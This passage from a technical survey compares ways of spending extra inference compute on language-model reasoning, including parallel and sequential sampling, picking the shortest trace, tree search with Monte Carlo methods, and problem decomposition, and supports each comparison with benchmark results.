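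In sequential search, the model can also write a complete solution, look at it and try again. This often does worse than separate attempts, although in principle it should do at least as well, since the model could ignore what it wrote before. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested three explanations for this in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They used models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) and problems from AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks.

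The way final answers were selected doesn't fully explain why sequential attempts did worse. Parallel attempts went through a majority vote or a set of tests, while the sequential method returned its last answer. When Gu and colleagues applied the same selection to the sequential attempts, they still did worse, although the gap narrowed in programming, where selection recovered correct programs that later rounds had broken.

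Another possibility was that earlier solutions confuse the model by making the input longer. To test this, Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% at every length.

The remaining explanation, reduced exploration, had the most support. Models given their earlier solutions used fewer thinking tokens, and their solutions were more alike than those from separate attempts. By the later rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on the programming problems. On one AIME question, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions contained the same false counting argument in almost the same words, and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735. Gu and colleagues found attention patterns typical of copying in Qwen3-14B, whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong.

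The study compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens. Later sequential solutions involved less thinking, so the sequential method may have used less computation, which could explain part of its deficit. When the models were shown each failed program's errors on all the tests, including those normally hidden from them, sequential search caught up with parallel sampling on two of the three models. Users rarely have such complete tests, but the result shows that an earlier failure can help when the model is told what was wrong with it.

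Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found the same lack of exploration more widely. They ran three sequential methods with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs got stuck within the first four rounds, reaching a group of similar answers they were unlikely to leave. Getting stuck does no harm if the answers are right, but at least 7.7% of these groups contained only wrong answers on problems where another run with the same model and method had settled on a right one.

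Alternating between two different models reduced the share of stuck runs by about 21 percentage points and raised coverage to 3.3 points above that of parallel sampling with the same number of attempts. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from models sticking to their own answers, and that sequential search can do better when they don't.

Sequential search can also outperform separate attempts with a single model. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model worked on competitive programming problems in rounds, checking and improving its solution each time. At 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49%, compared with about 45% for separate attempts. The sequential method did better at every token budget, but its gains eventually leveled off. Combining the two methods gave the best results, with up to 16 separate threads of 16 rounds each.

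*PaCoRe* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. It runs many attempts in parallel, condenses each into a short message, and starts the next round of attempts from these messages. The model can build on earlier work without fitting every trace into its limited input, so the total across all attempts can reach millions of tokens.

### Comparisons at a fixed budget

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared one long reasoning trace with several separate ones at equal numbers of thinking tokens. They used three small models from January 2025, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. To lengthen a trace, they blocked the model from ending its thinking and inserted the word "Wait". For parallel sampling, they divided the same budget among separate traces and took a majority vote.

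On grade-school arithmetic problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal traces of about 385 tokens. Extending the traces to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but extending them to about 16,000 lowered it to 70.3%. Splitting the same 16,000 tokens across separate attempts raised accuracy to about 92%. Separate attempts also did better than one long trace on harder mathematics, including AIME 2024.

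This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue after it has finished, but much weaker evidence against long searches, because these models had already reached an answer and had no particular reason to keep looking. A long trace on a hard Sudoku, by contrast, explores branches that the solver needs to rule out.

Yang and colleagues tested more recent models and measured the total cost in dollars. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 46 correctly in one attempt each. It answered 48 correctly when it could criticize and revise its answer, and 52 when it made three attempts and then judged them itself. The average cost per problem was 5.1 cents for one attempt, 9.6 cents with revision and 17.6 cents with three attempts and a judge. Each additional correct answer cost about $1.35 with revision and $1.25 with separate attempts, a difference too small to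 mean much on 60 problems.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the same problems with one attempt each, at 10.3 cents per problem. Compared with a single Flash attempt, each additional correct answer cost about 28 cents. The price of a stronger model is therefore worth checking before paying for a more elaborate search.

In programming, the selection method made a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the same sets of three programs, written by five models for 100 problems. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 choices were correct. Choosing by running the programs on the example inputs that came with each problem raised this to 453. Part of the gap arose because the models sometimes failed to name a choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have added 61 correct answers with no extra computation.

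### Choosing the shortest attempt

When several attempts at the same problem disagree and no checker is available, their length offers a clue about which is correct. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 answers per question with four models and compared the shortest trace, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics contests.

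| Model and release date | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, March 2025 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest traces didn't always score highest. On AIME 2025, for example, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest traces and 72.3% with randomly chosen ones. Individual results vary a good deal because each contest has only 30 problems, but the longest traces did worse than random ones in every case.

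Choosing the shortest trace also saves time, because the other attempts can stop as soon as one finishes. A safer version waits for the first three attempts to finish and takes a majority vote among their answers. Hassid and colleagues found that this method did better than a vote over all the attempts at every computing budget they tried, and took up to a third less time.

QwQ-32B still used more tokens on harder problems, about 8,400 on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 22,300 on the hardest third. For a given problem, though, correct traces were usually shorter than incorrect ones and changed direction less often. A short trace probably means the model found a good approach early. Cutting off a long trace wouldn't give the model that approach, so trace length is useful for choosing among finished attempts but not for setting a tight token budget.

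*The Virtues of Brevity* (Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) tested the same rule with five attempts per problem, using DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, all from the first half of 2025. On 400 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.0% on an average attempt, 89.0% with the shortest and 89.2% with a majority vote. The other two models showed similar gains. Choosing the shortest attempt helped less on programming problems, which don't suit voting. DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.7 percentage points and Qwen3-32B gained 0.9, while Grok-3-mini lost 0.3.

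Newer models may follow this pattern less closely, since developers can train them to waste fewer tokens. However, Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts at block stacking also tended to be long.

### Which form to use

For a problem with only a few steps, separate attempts usually work better, provided the model sometimes solves it in a short trace. For a long series of choices that depend on each other, each attempt needs enough tokens to backtrack. A user can estimate how many by running typical problems with a generous limit and measuring the successful traces. If most of them take between 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, a budget of 32,000 is better divided into three attempts of about 10,000 tokens than eight of 4,000, which would usually be too short.

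Earlier failures are worth keeping if they narrow down what to try next, as an error message or a rule broken by a proposed schedule can. If the model has only its previous answer to go on, it is likely to repeat that answer, so a fresh attempt is more useful.

Separate attempts compare much better with one long search when a checker is available. Suppose one 32,000-token trace solves a particular problem 60% of the time. With a checker, eight short attempts do as well if each succeeds just 11% of the time, because 1 − 0.89^8 is about 61%. On average, only about one of the eight would be correct, so a vote would rarely choose that answer. Without a checker, the long trace is better unless the short attempts are right often enough for the correct answer to be the most common.

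An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't make eight separate attempts and keep the best result unless each attempt has its own copy of the environment. For a deep problem with a good checker, such as a large program with thorough tests, it makes sense to run several long attempts and give each one the error messages from its own work as it goes.

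## Running the search tree from outside the model

When a separate program runs the search, the model's input contains only one state at a time, so failed branches don't take up room as they would in one long trace. But the model can't learn from a failed branch unless the program adds an explanation of what went wrong to its input.

### The Tree of Thoughts loop

Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still use its basic loop. On the game of making 24, the program by Yao and colleagues worked as follows:

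1. Propose: the program shows GPT-4 the numbers still in play and asks for possible next equations, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
2. Score: GPT-4 tries a few combinations of each new set of numbers and rates its chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks for each rating three times.
3. Select: the program keeps the five sets with the best ratings and deletes the others.
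4. Expand: the program asks for next equations from each of the five, and the loop repeats until one number is left.

As Sharon points out, this version can't return to a state it has dropped, so it relies on keeping several states at once. In the example, four of the 24 first moves can still lead to a solution. A program that kept one move at random would have a usable one 17% of the time, and one that kept five would have at least one usable move 64% of the time. GPT-4's ratings were better than chance, but the number of states kept still mattered. The program solved 45% of the puzzles when it kept one state per level, and the 74% reported earlier when it kept five.

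The search used about 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,700 for the hundred separate chains of thought that reached 49% coverage.

For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version that backtracks. The program fills in the most promising word, then prompts GPT-4 to assess whether each remaining clue can still be answered. If GPT-4 rates any clue impossible, the program returns to the previous board. This version got 60% of the words right, compared with 20% for one that couldn't backtrack.

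Some of the pruning was wrong because GPT-4 rejected rare words it didn't recognize. Turning pruning off lowered the share of correct words to about 42%, but the search then reached the full solution to three crosswords that the pruning version hadn't solved within its 100-step limit.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps revising its estimates of states as results come in, whereas Tree of Thoughts rates a state and moves on. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for computer Go in 2006, and it later became part of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each round into four phases. In selection, the program starts at the root and follows a rule down the tree until it reaches a state it hasn't expanded. In expansion, the model proposes next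 steps from that state. In simulation, the model continues to a final answer, which receives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In backpropagation, the program updates the average reward and number of visits for every state on the path. Many versions save tokens by replacing the simulation with a score from a trained model.

The selection rule picks the branch with the highest value of

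mean value + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of those visits that went down the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favors less-visited branches. Suppose N is 12 and c is 1. Branch A has averaged 0.6 over 10 visits, and branch B has averaged 0.5 over 2.

- A: 0.6 + √(ln 12 / 10) = 1.10
- B: 0.5 + √(ln 12 / 2) = 1.61

The program chooses B because two visits give little evidence of how good it is. If B's average stays at 0.5, the program visits B six times in a row before returning to A. With c = 0.1, the values would be 0.65 for A and 0.61 for B, and the program would choose A immediately.

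Repeatedly visiting branches can be expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that estimated the values of states by running simulations to the end. On a single math problem, one tree used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100. The search also kept abandoning states that already had the highest possible value, probably because of the bonus for less-visited branches.

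The bonus causes another problem with text, because the same idea can appear in many wordings. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search. Two branches used the same substitution to reach the same quadratic equation, in different words, and a third used a different method. The first wording had eight visits, and the other two branches had one each. With c = 1 and ten visits in total, the standard rule gives both of the one-visit branches a bonus of 1.52. If visits to the same idea were counted together, the reworded branch's bonus would fall to 0.51, and the search would be more likely to try the third branch's method.

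Zhang and colleagues added a small component that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how familiar a branch is. Replacing ordinary visit counts with these estimates raised average accuracy on five sets of math problems by 3.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Both models had been trained with the estimates, which may have given the estimates an advantage in this comparison.

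### How outside searches use their budgets

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of outside search at budgets from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. One was a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The other merged branches when the similarity in meaning between two neighboring steps passed a fixed threshold, keeping one step and permanently deleting the other's unexplored continuations. The problems came from MATH-500 and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The table shows how often each search reached any final answer, right or wrong.

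| Problems | Model | Search | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama 3B | Monte Carlo | 29.4% | 71.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3B | Merging | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 8B | Monte Carlo | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 8B | Merging | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3B | Monte Carlo | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3B | Merging | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | Monte Carlo | 67.4% | 99.2% |
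| GSM8K | Llama 8B | Merging | 94.2% | 93.6% |

Limited to 3,000 tokens, the Monte Carlo search often ran out before completing a single solution. It has little to guide it until some solutions are complete, so it spreads its first tokens over many partial ones. With more tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

The merging search usually reached an answer sooner but couldn't use a larger token budget. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. With the smaller model, it ran out of states to expand in 1,308 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents different steps in similar ways, so the fixed threshold merged steps that should have stayed separate.

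Both Llama models were small and not trained to reason at length. A current reasoning model can spend 10,000 tokens on one trace, so these budgets are a poor guide to how many tokens it would need in an outside search. The study also didn't compare either search with a single chain of thought, so it doesn't show whether either was worth running. It does show why it helps to record the reason each search stopped. A larger budget may help a search that ran out of tokens, but if a search ran out of states, the pruning or merging rule needs to change first.

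A larger token budget can also make a search less accurate. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested a method modeled on AlphaZero, which uses a trained network to estimate the value of each state. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem but 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. In the failed searches, the program made most of its visits to a few branches and then chose the most visited one.

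Their remedy divides the visits more evenly at the root. With eight candidate steps and 24 visits, each candidate gets one visit, and the program drops the weaker half. The remaining four get two more visits each, and the best two of those get four more each. With this change and some random noise in the choice of candidates, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4%.

### Proposals and scores

A search run from outside the model can fail because the model never proposes the right step or because the program drops that step after a bad score. Yao and colleagues separated these causes on the game of 24 by using different models to propose and score steps. The search solved 74% of the puzzles when GPT-4 did both, 64% when GPT-4 proposed and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored, and only 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 scored.

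Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, found a more extreme case when they ran Monte Carlo tree search on crosswords with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 127 requests for a next word, 81% of the proposals were duplicates. The program raised the temperature in response to duplicates to make sampling more random, but this didn't help. Even with scores based on the true answers, the search completed none of the 30 crosswords, while a single chain of reasoning completed two. Li and Tao conclude that the lack of variety in the proposals limited the search more than the quality of the scores did.

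Repeated samples are often similar, probably because sampling picks one token at a time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) also notes that random changes in tokens often produce different wording for similar content. Asking for several different steps in one request can reduce repetition, and Yao and colleagues recommend it when each step is only a word or a line. But Sharon warns that models may list only a few familiar ideas, so separate requests can give more variety.

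A program that can list the legal moves itself doesn't depend on the model to suggest a variety of moves. In Li and Tao's block-stacking test, the program could fall back on a legal move that the model hadn't suggested. Search raised the success rate from 27% to 67%, but it also raised the total cost for 30 problems from $1.48 to $21.99.

Scoring was the main problem on another of their tasks, writing database queries to answer questions about maps. The model that judged the queries gave higher scores to long but wrong ones, and the search answered none of three questions correctly, at about $6 per question. A single chain answered four out of ten, at about 6 cents per question. Three questions are too few to measure a success rate, but they show that varied proposals are not enough when the scores are misleading. To tell the two failures apart, a user can check the search log for a correct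 step among the deleted proposals. If there is one, the scoring needs work. If no correct step was ever proposed, the search needs better proposals.

### Branching only where needed

Many steps in a solution are routine. If a problem says that Ana buys three boxes of six eggs, asking for five alternatives to 3 × 6 = 18 wastes tokens. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each branching point. In the simpler version, the model proposes one next step, and a judge, which can be the same model, decides whether the step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the program accepts the step. Another version samples several next steps and branches only when no more than half of them agree.

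With Qwen3-32B as both the solver and the judge, the simpler check cut total running time by 77% to 82%. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems from each set, with Tree of Thoughts as the underlying search.

| Problems | Single chain | Full tree | Tree with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 87% | 86% |

On GSM8K, the full tree solved just two more problems than a single chain, so there was little reason to search at all.

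A weak judge can remove the benefit of searching. When Llama 3 8B did both jobs on MATH-500, adding the check lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%, below the 34% of a single chain. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge raised accuracy to 36%, but the time saving was then only 40%. The paper's summary gives savings of 75% to 85%, which not all of its results support. The version that compares several samples was less dependable. It sometimes took longer than the full tree because a few problems led to very long chains.

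### Comparisons with current reasoning models

None of these studies compares an outside search with one long trace from a leading current reasoning model using the same amount of compute. Ugadiarov and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and compared their searches with choosing the best of 32 separate attempts. On the game of 24, their AlphaZero-style search averaged 74% with at most 2,000 tokens, while best-of-32 scored 54% with 2,500. Both methods scored candidates with the same network, so this is good evidence that search helped this model.

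The result may not carry over to models that can backtrack in their own traces. If a model follows one path from start to finish, a program that lets it return to an earlier state adds a new ability. A reasoning model can already backtrack to some extent, and asking it for one short step at a time may prevent it from doing so. Outside search would still keep an exact record of what the model has tried, which should help most on problems with many similar states.

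Published results are also hard to compare with each other. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, note that reported gains often mix the effect of the search with differences in model size, scoring costs and hardware. They suggest estimating the total computation per problem as

2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V,

where P₁ and T₁ are the parameters and tokens of the model that proposes steps, P₂ and T₂ are those of the model that scores them, and V is the cost of any outside checking. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens of proposals and a 32-billion-parameter judge writes 5,000 tokens of scores. The judge writes only a third of the tokens but does two-thirds of the computation. A fair test would give a single reasoning model the same total.

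### Search with a dependable checker

Running the search from outside the model is most useful for tasks with a reliable checker. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey finds that tree search works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where tests or exact answers can confirm a solution. When scores are unreliable, a longer search can reduce accuracy because it has more chances to find a wrong answer that scores well.

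*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for programming tasks in which each state is a complete program with a score, such as the share of available tests it passes. At each step, the search either asks the model for a new program or has it revise an existing one using the test results. To decide, it estimates a range of likely scores for each option, draws one score at random from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range, so it still gets chosen sometimes. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a reasoning model, this method did better than repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search at the same budget.

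Formal proof gives the program more detailed feedback. In the proof language Lean, a state is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a command that simplifies or splits one of them. Lean rejects an invalid command at once and otherwise returns the new list, so the program can discard invalid steps without using a model to judge them. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

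AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2024, combined Lean with an AlphaZero-style search. After people translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, it solved three of the six, although some took up to three days.

Even Lean can't identify every dead end. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), proving that n is even would be enough, and Lean would accept a step that replaces the goal with that statement. But n isn't always even, so the new goal can't be proved. A more useful step splits the problem into the cases where n is even and where n is odd. The program still needs a score to help it choose between valid steps like these, but a bad score can only waste time, because Lean won't accept a false proof.

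A checker that works only on finished answers is just as useful for parallel sampling, which is much simpler to set up than tree search. Ma and colleagues' model, for example, proved theorems efficiently without a tree, using Lean to check separate attempts. An outside tree search is more likely to justify the extra work when the checker can also test partial solutions, because the program can then drop a faulty branch before the model spends thousands of tokens finishing it.

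## Splitting a problem into sub-problems

Splitting a problem into sub-problems gives a model smaller parts to solve, and it can work on each one without keeping track of the rest of the problem. But every part is necessary, so one wrong answer can spoil the result, whereas a search tree's branches are alternatives and only one has to succeed.

### The procedure

Suppose a school takes 95 students and 8 teachers to a museum. A bus seats 50 people and costs $570 for the day. Tickets cost $9 for students and nothing for teachers, and the students split the total equally. To find what each student pays, a model can decompose the problem as follows:

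1. Choose the parts: the number of buses, the cost of the buses and the cost of the tickets.
2. Order them by dependence. The cost of the buses depends on their number, so it comes later. The cost of the tickets depends on neither, so the model can work it out at any point.
3. Solve each part, using the earlier answers it depends on. This gives 3 buses, $1,710 and $855.
4. Check each part. Three buses have 150 seats for 103 people, and two would have only 100.
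5. Combine the answers. The total is $2,565, so each student pays $27.

Two prompting methods from 2022 are early versions of this procedure. In least-to-most prompting, by Denny Zhou and colleagues, the model lists simpler sub-problems and solves them in sequence, with the earlier answers in its context. Decomposed prompting, by Tushar Khot and colleagues, gives each kind of sub-problem its own prompt.

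### Ten parts at 95%

If a problem has ten necessary parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten succeed with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. Suppose the model instead makes three independent attempts at each part and takes the majority answer. With p = 0.95, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 99.3%,

and all ten parts then succeed 93% of the time.

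This takes 30 attempts at parts. The same work would produce three complete solutions, but a majority vote on their final answers is right 65% of the time, because an error in any part makes the whole solution wrong. A good checker does better than voting. If it catches every wrong answer and the model gets one retry per part, all ten parts succeed 97.5% of the time, with an average of 10.5 attempts.

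The calculation for voting assumes that the attempts fail independently, but they come from the same model and the same wording, so they may share a misreading. If the model gets one of the ten parts right only 30% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, a majority of three gets that part right 22% of the time. Voting on all ten parts then raises the overall chance from 19% to 20% but triples the work.

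Voting and checking don't catch a wrong split. Suppose the first part had been "How many buses do 95 students need?" The correct answer is two, so all three attempts would probably agree, and a checker that compared seats with students would accept it. Even if every later calculation were right, the model would still conclude that each student pays $21. If a model chooses a correct split 80% of the time, a 93% success rate on the parts gives about 74% overall, and even perfect work on the parts guarantees only 80%.

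### A million parts

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and had it make one move per call. Each call supplied a written strategy, the current position and the previous move. A program kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a margin of k votes with probability

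1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With one error per 1,000 answers, the full run would have a 35% chance of success at a margin of two votes and a 99.9% chance at a margin of three. The system solved the puzzle without any errors.

Voting takes little computation when the parts are small, because short answers often match exactly. By the paper's cost formula, if a model makes an error on 1% of steps, a million-step task takes about twice as much computation when split into 100-step parts as when split into single steps. With 1,000-step parts, it takes about 17,000 times as much as with single steps.

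Errors were not fully independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors had been independent, and one step needed 18 rounds. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the shared errors by discarding overlong or badly formatted answers and sampling again.

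The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long decomposition, but the experimenters supplied the split and the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues note that how to find a good split automatically is a separate, open question.

### Splitting short questions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, compared three ways of spending extra calls to a model:

- *Deepening*: the model solves the problem again with its previous attempt in view, and stops when two answers in a row agree or after three rounds.
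- *Splitting*: the model lists sub-questions in order, answers each with the earlier answers in view, and combines them. If it lists only one, it answers directly. (The paper calls this method Prune, but it doesn't involve pruning a search tree.)
- *Sampling*: parallel sampling with five attempts and a majority vote.

The baseline was a single attempt. The tests covered chained factual questions with the relevant passages supplied (MuSiQue), expert academic questions (HLE), general reasoning (BBEH), graduate-level multiple choice (SuperGPQA) and olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Three models were tested on all five benchmarks, except that Qwen3.6-plus was not run on Omni-MATH, which left 14 comparisons. The last three columns give the change from the baseline in percentage points.

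| Test | Model | One attempt | Deepening | Splitting | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.94% | −1.25 | +0.49 | +4.42 |
| MuSiQue | MiniMax-M3 | 73.35% | +1.88 | +0.88 | +2.50 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3.6-plus | 77.08% | +0.41 | −2.17 | +1.38 |
| HLE | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.34% | +1.48 | +1.34 | +6.59 |
| HLE | MiniMax-M3 | 22.40% | +5.40 | +1.40 | +8.60 |
| HLE | Qwen3.6-plus | 16.39% | +2.95 | −1.31 | +0.66 |
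| BBEH | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.50% | −2.50 | −1.00 | +13.50 |
| BBEH | MiniMax-M3 | 26.50% | +6.00 | +4.00 | +10.50 |
| BBEH | Qwen3.6-plus | 66.67% | +2.08 | +2.08 | +5.73 |
| SuperGPQA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.33% | +0.67 | +2.34 | +7.00 |
| SuperGPQA | MiniMax-M3 | 58.53% | +4.01 | +0.67 | +6.69 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen3.6-plus | 69.67% | +2.33 | 0.00 | +2.33 |
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.11% | 0.00 | +2.68 | +6.35 |
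| Omni-MATH | MiniMax-M3 | 30.14% | +7.09 | +1.77 | +7.45 |

On average, deepening gained 2.18 points with 2.23 calls per question, splitting gained 0.94 with 4.04 calls, and sampling gained 5.98 with 4.85 calls. Each call beyond the first added 1.77 points in deepening, 0.31 in splitting and 1.55 in sampling. Splitting lowered scores by an average of 0.27 points even on MuSiQue, where the questions are chains of simpler ones.

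Much of sampling's gain came from questions on which the single attempt produced no answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used up its 16,000-token budget and returned nothing on 51.2% of the HLE questions. Five attempts cut this to 32.2%, since only one attempt has to finish to give an answer. Across the 14 comparisons, the gain from sampling rose with the share of empty baseline answers (correlation 0.72). Qwen3.6-plus never ran out of tokens and gained 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the other two models.

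The study doesn't measure how much of the gain came from questions that gained an answer, but the HLE figures allow a rough estimate. When a single DeepSeek attempt produced an answer, it was right 27% of the time. If the 19% of questions that gained an answer had the same success rate, they would account for 5.2 of the 6.6 points. Those questions were probably harder than average, so the true figure may be lower. Allowing more tokens, or asking the model for a final answer based on its unfinished reasoning, might achieve much of this gain with less compute than five attempts.

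As the paper describes them, all three methods prompt the model to commit to an answer when it runs out of tokens, while the baseline is one plain call. Some of each method's gain may come from this difference.

The study has other limits. The methods used different numbers of calls, and the study included no significance tests. A single score on 200 questions is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so many of the small differences for splitting could be noise. Connection failures removed 195 of the 500 HLE questions for Qwen3.6-plus. The splitting method did not check or vote on individual parts, and sampling had no checker to choose the best answer.

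Splitting every problem can also waste tokens on easy ones. *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (Qasim, Zhang and Rehman, 2026) compares a fixed three-level split with a selective method that first predicts a problem's difficulty. On the easiest quarter of GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 89.1% with the fixed split, using about 2,000 tokens per problem, and 94.2% with the selective method, using 367 tokens. On the hardest quarter, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens, and the selective one scored about 3 points higher. These figures are approximate, because the scores for the four quarters don't average to the overall scores in the paper.

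The difficulty predictor was a separately trained model. When Qasim and colleagues instead prompted a model to estimate each problem's complexity, accuracy was 77.4%, about 10 points lower than with no decomposition. A model's prompted estimate is therefore weak evidence that a problem needs splitting.

### A model that calls itself

Decomposition has a stronger theoretical advantage when the work doesn't fit into a model's *context*, the text it can draw on at one time. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model with two special commands. "Call" pauses the current work and opens a fresh context that contains only a sub-problem. "Return" closes that context, discards its working and passes the answer back. The model can make further calls while working on a sub-problem.

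Let n be the length of the input and S(n) a limit on the size of each context, with S(n) at least n. The main theorem is

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts proportional to S(n) and no limit on the depth of calls or the total number of tokens. A model with the same context but no calls can solve only problems that take up to about S(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

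The saving is possible because each context needs to hold only the input and a short label for the current step. Twenty binary digits are enough to label a million steps. To find the state at one step, the model can call itself to find the relevant states at the step before, and so on back to the start. These calls must be deeply nested. With a fixed number of levels, the model can do no more than a model that keeps a single context and periodically summarizes its work.

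The theorem concerns an idealized network of fixed size whose numerical precision grows slowly with the context. It proves that a suitable network exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. The context must still hold the input. Recursion saves context but can require an enormous amount of computation, because the depth of calls may be exponential and the model may solve the same sub-problem many times unless it stores the answers.

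The experiments used much shallower searches. In one, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions. Each recursive call fixed one more value. The model scored 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which were not in its training. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88%, 65% and 51%. Guessing gives 50%. But only the small model had trained on solutions to such puzzles, so this comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from that of training.

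Yang, Srebro and Li ran a fairer test on 4 × 4 Go boards, training identical small networks on the same searches, written either as one continuous trace or as separate recursive calls. The recursive version reproduced the whole search correctly for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for the continuous trace. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version scored 38.5% and the continuous trace 1.0%. The largest context was 54 tokens for the recursive version and 16,356 for the continuous trace. Final-answer accuracy differed much less, at 99.2% and 96.9% on the ordinary test positions, partly because a network can guess the winner without a valid search.

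### Long inputs

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) used decomposition to process very long texts. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python program, outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to other model calls, then combines the results. In the main tests, GPT-5 ran the program and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the first level of calls. The table shows scores out of 100.

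| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labeling and counting entries (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

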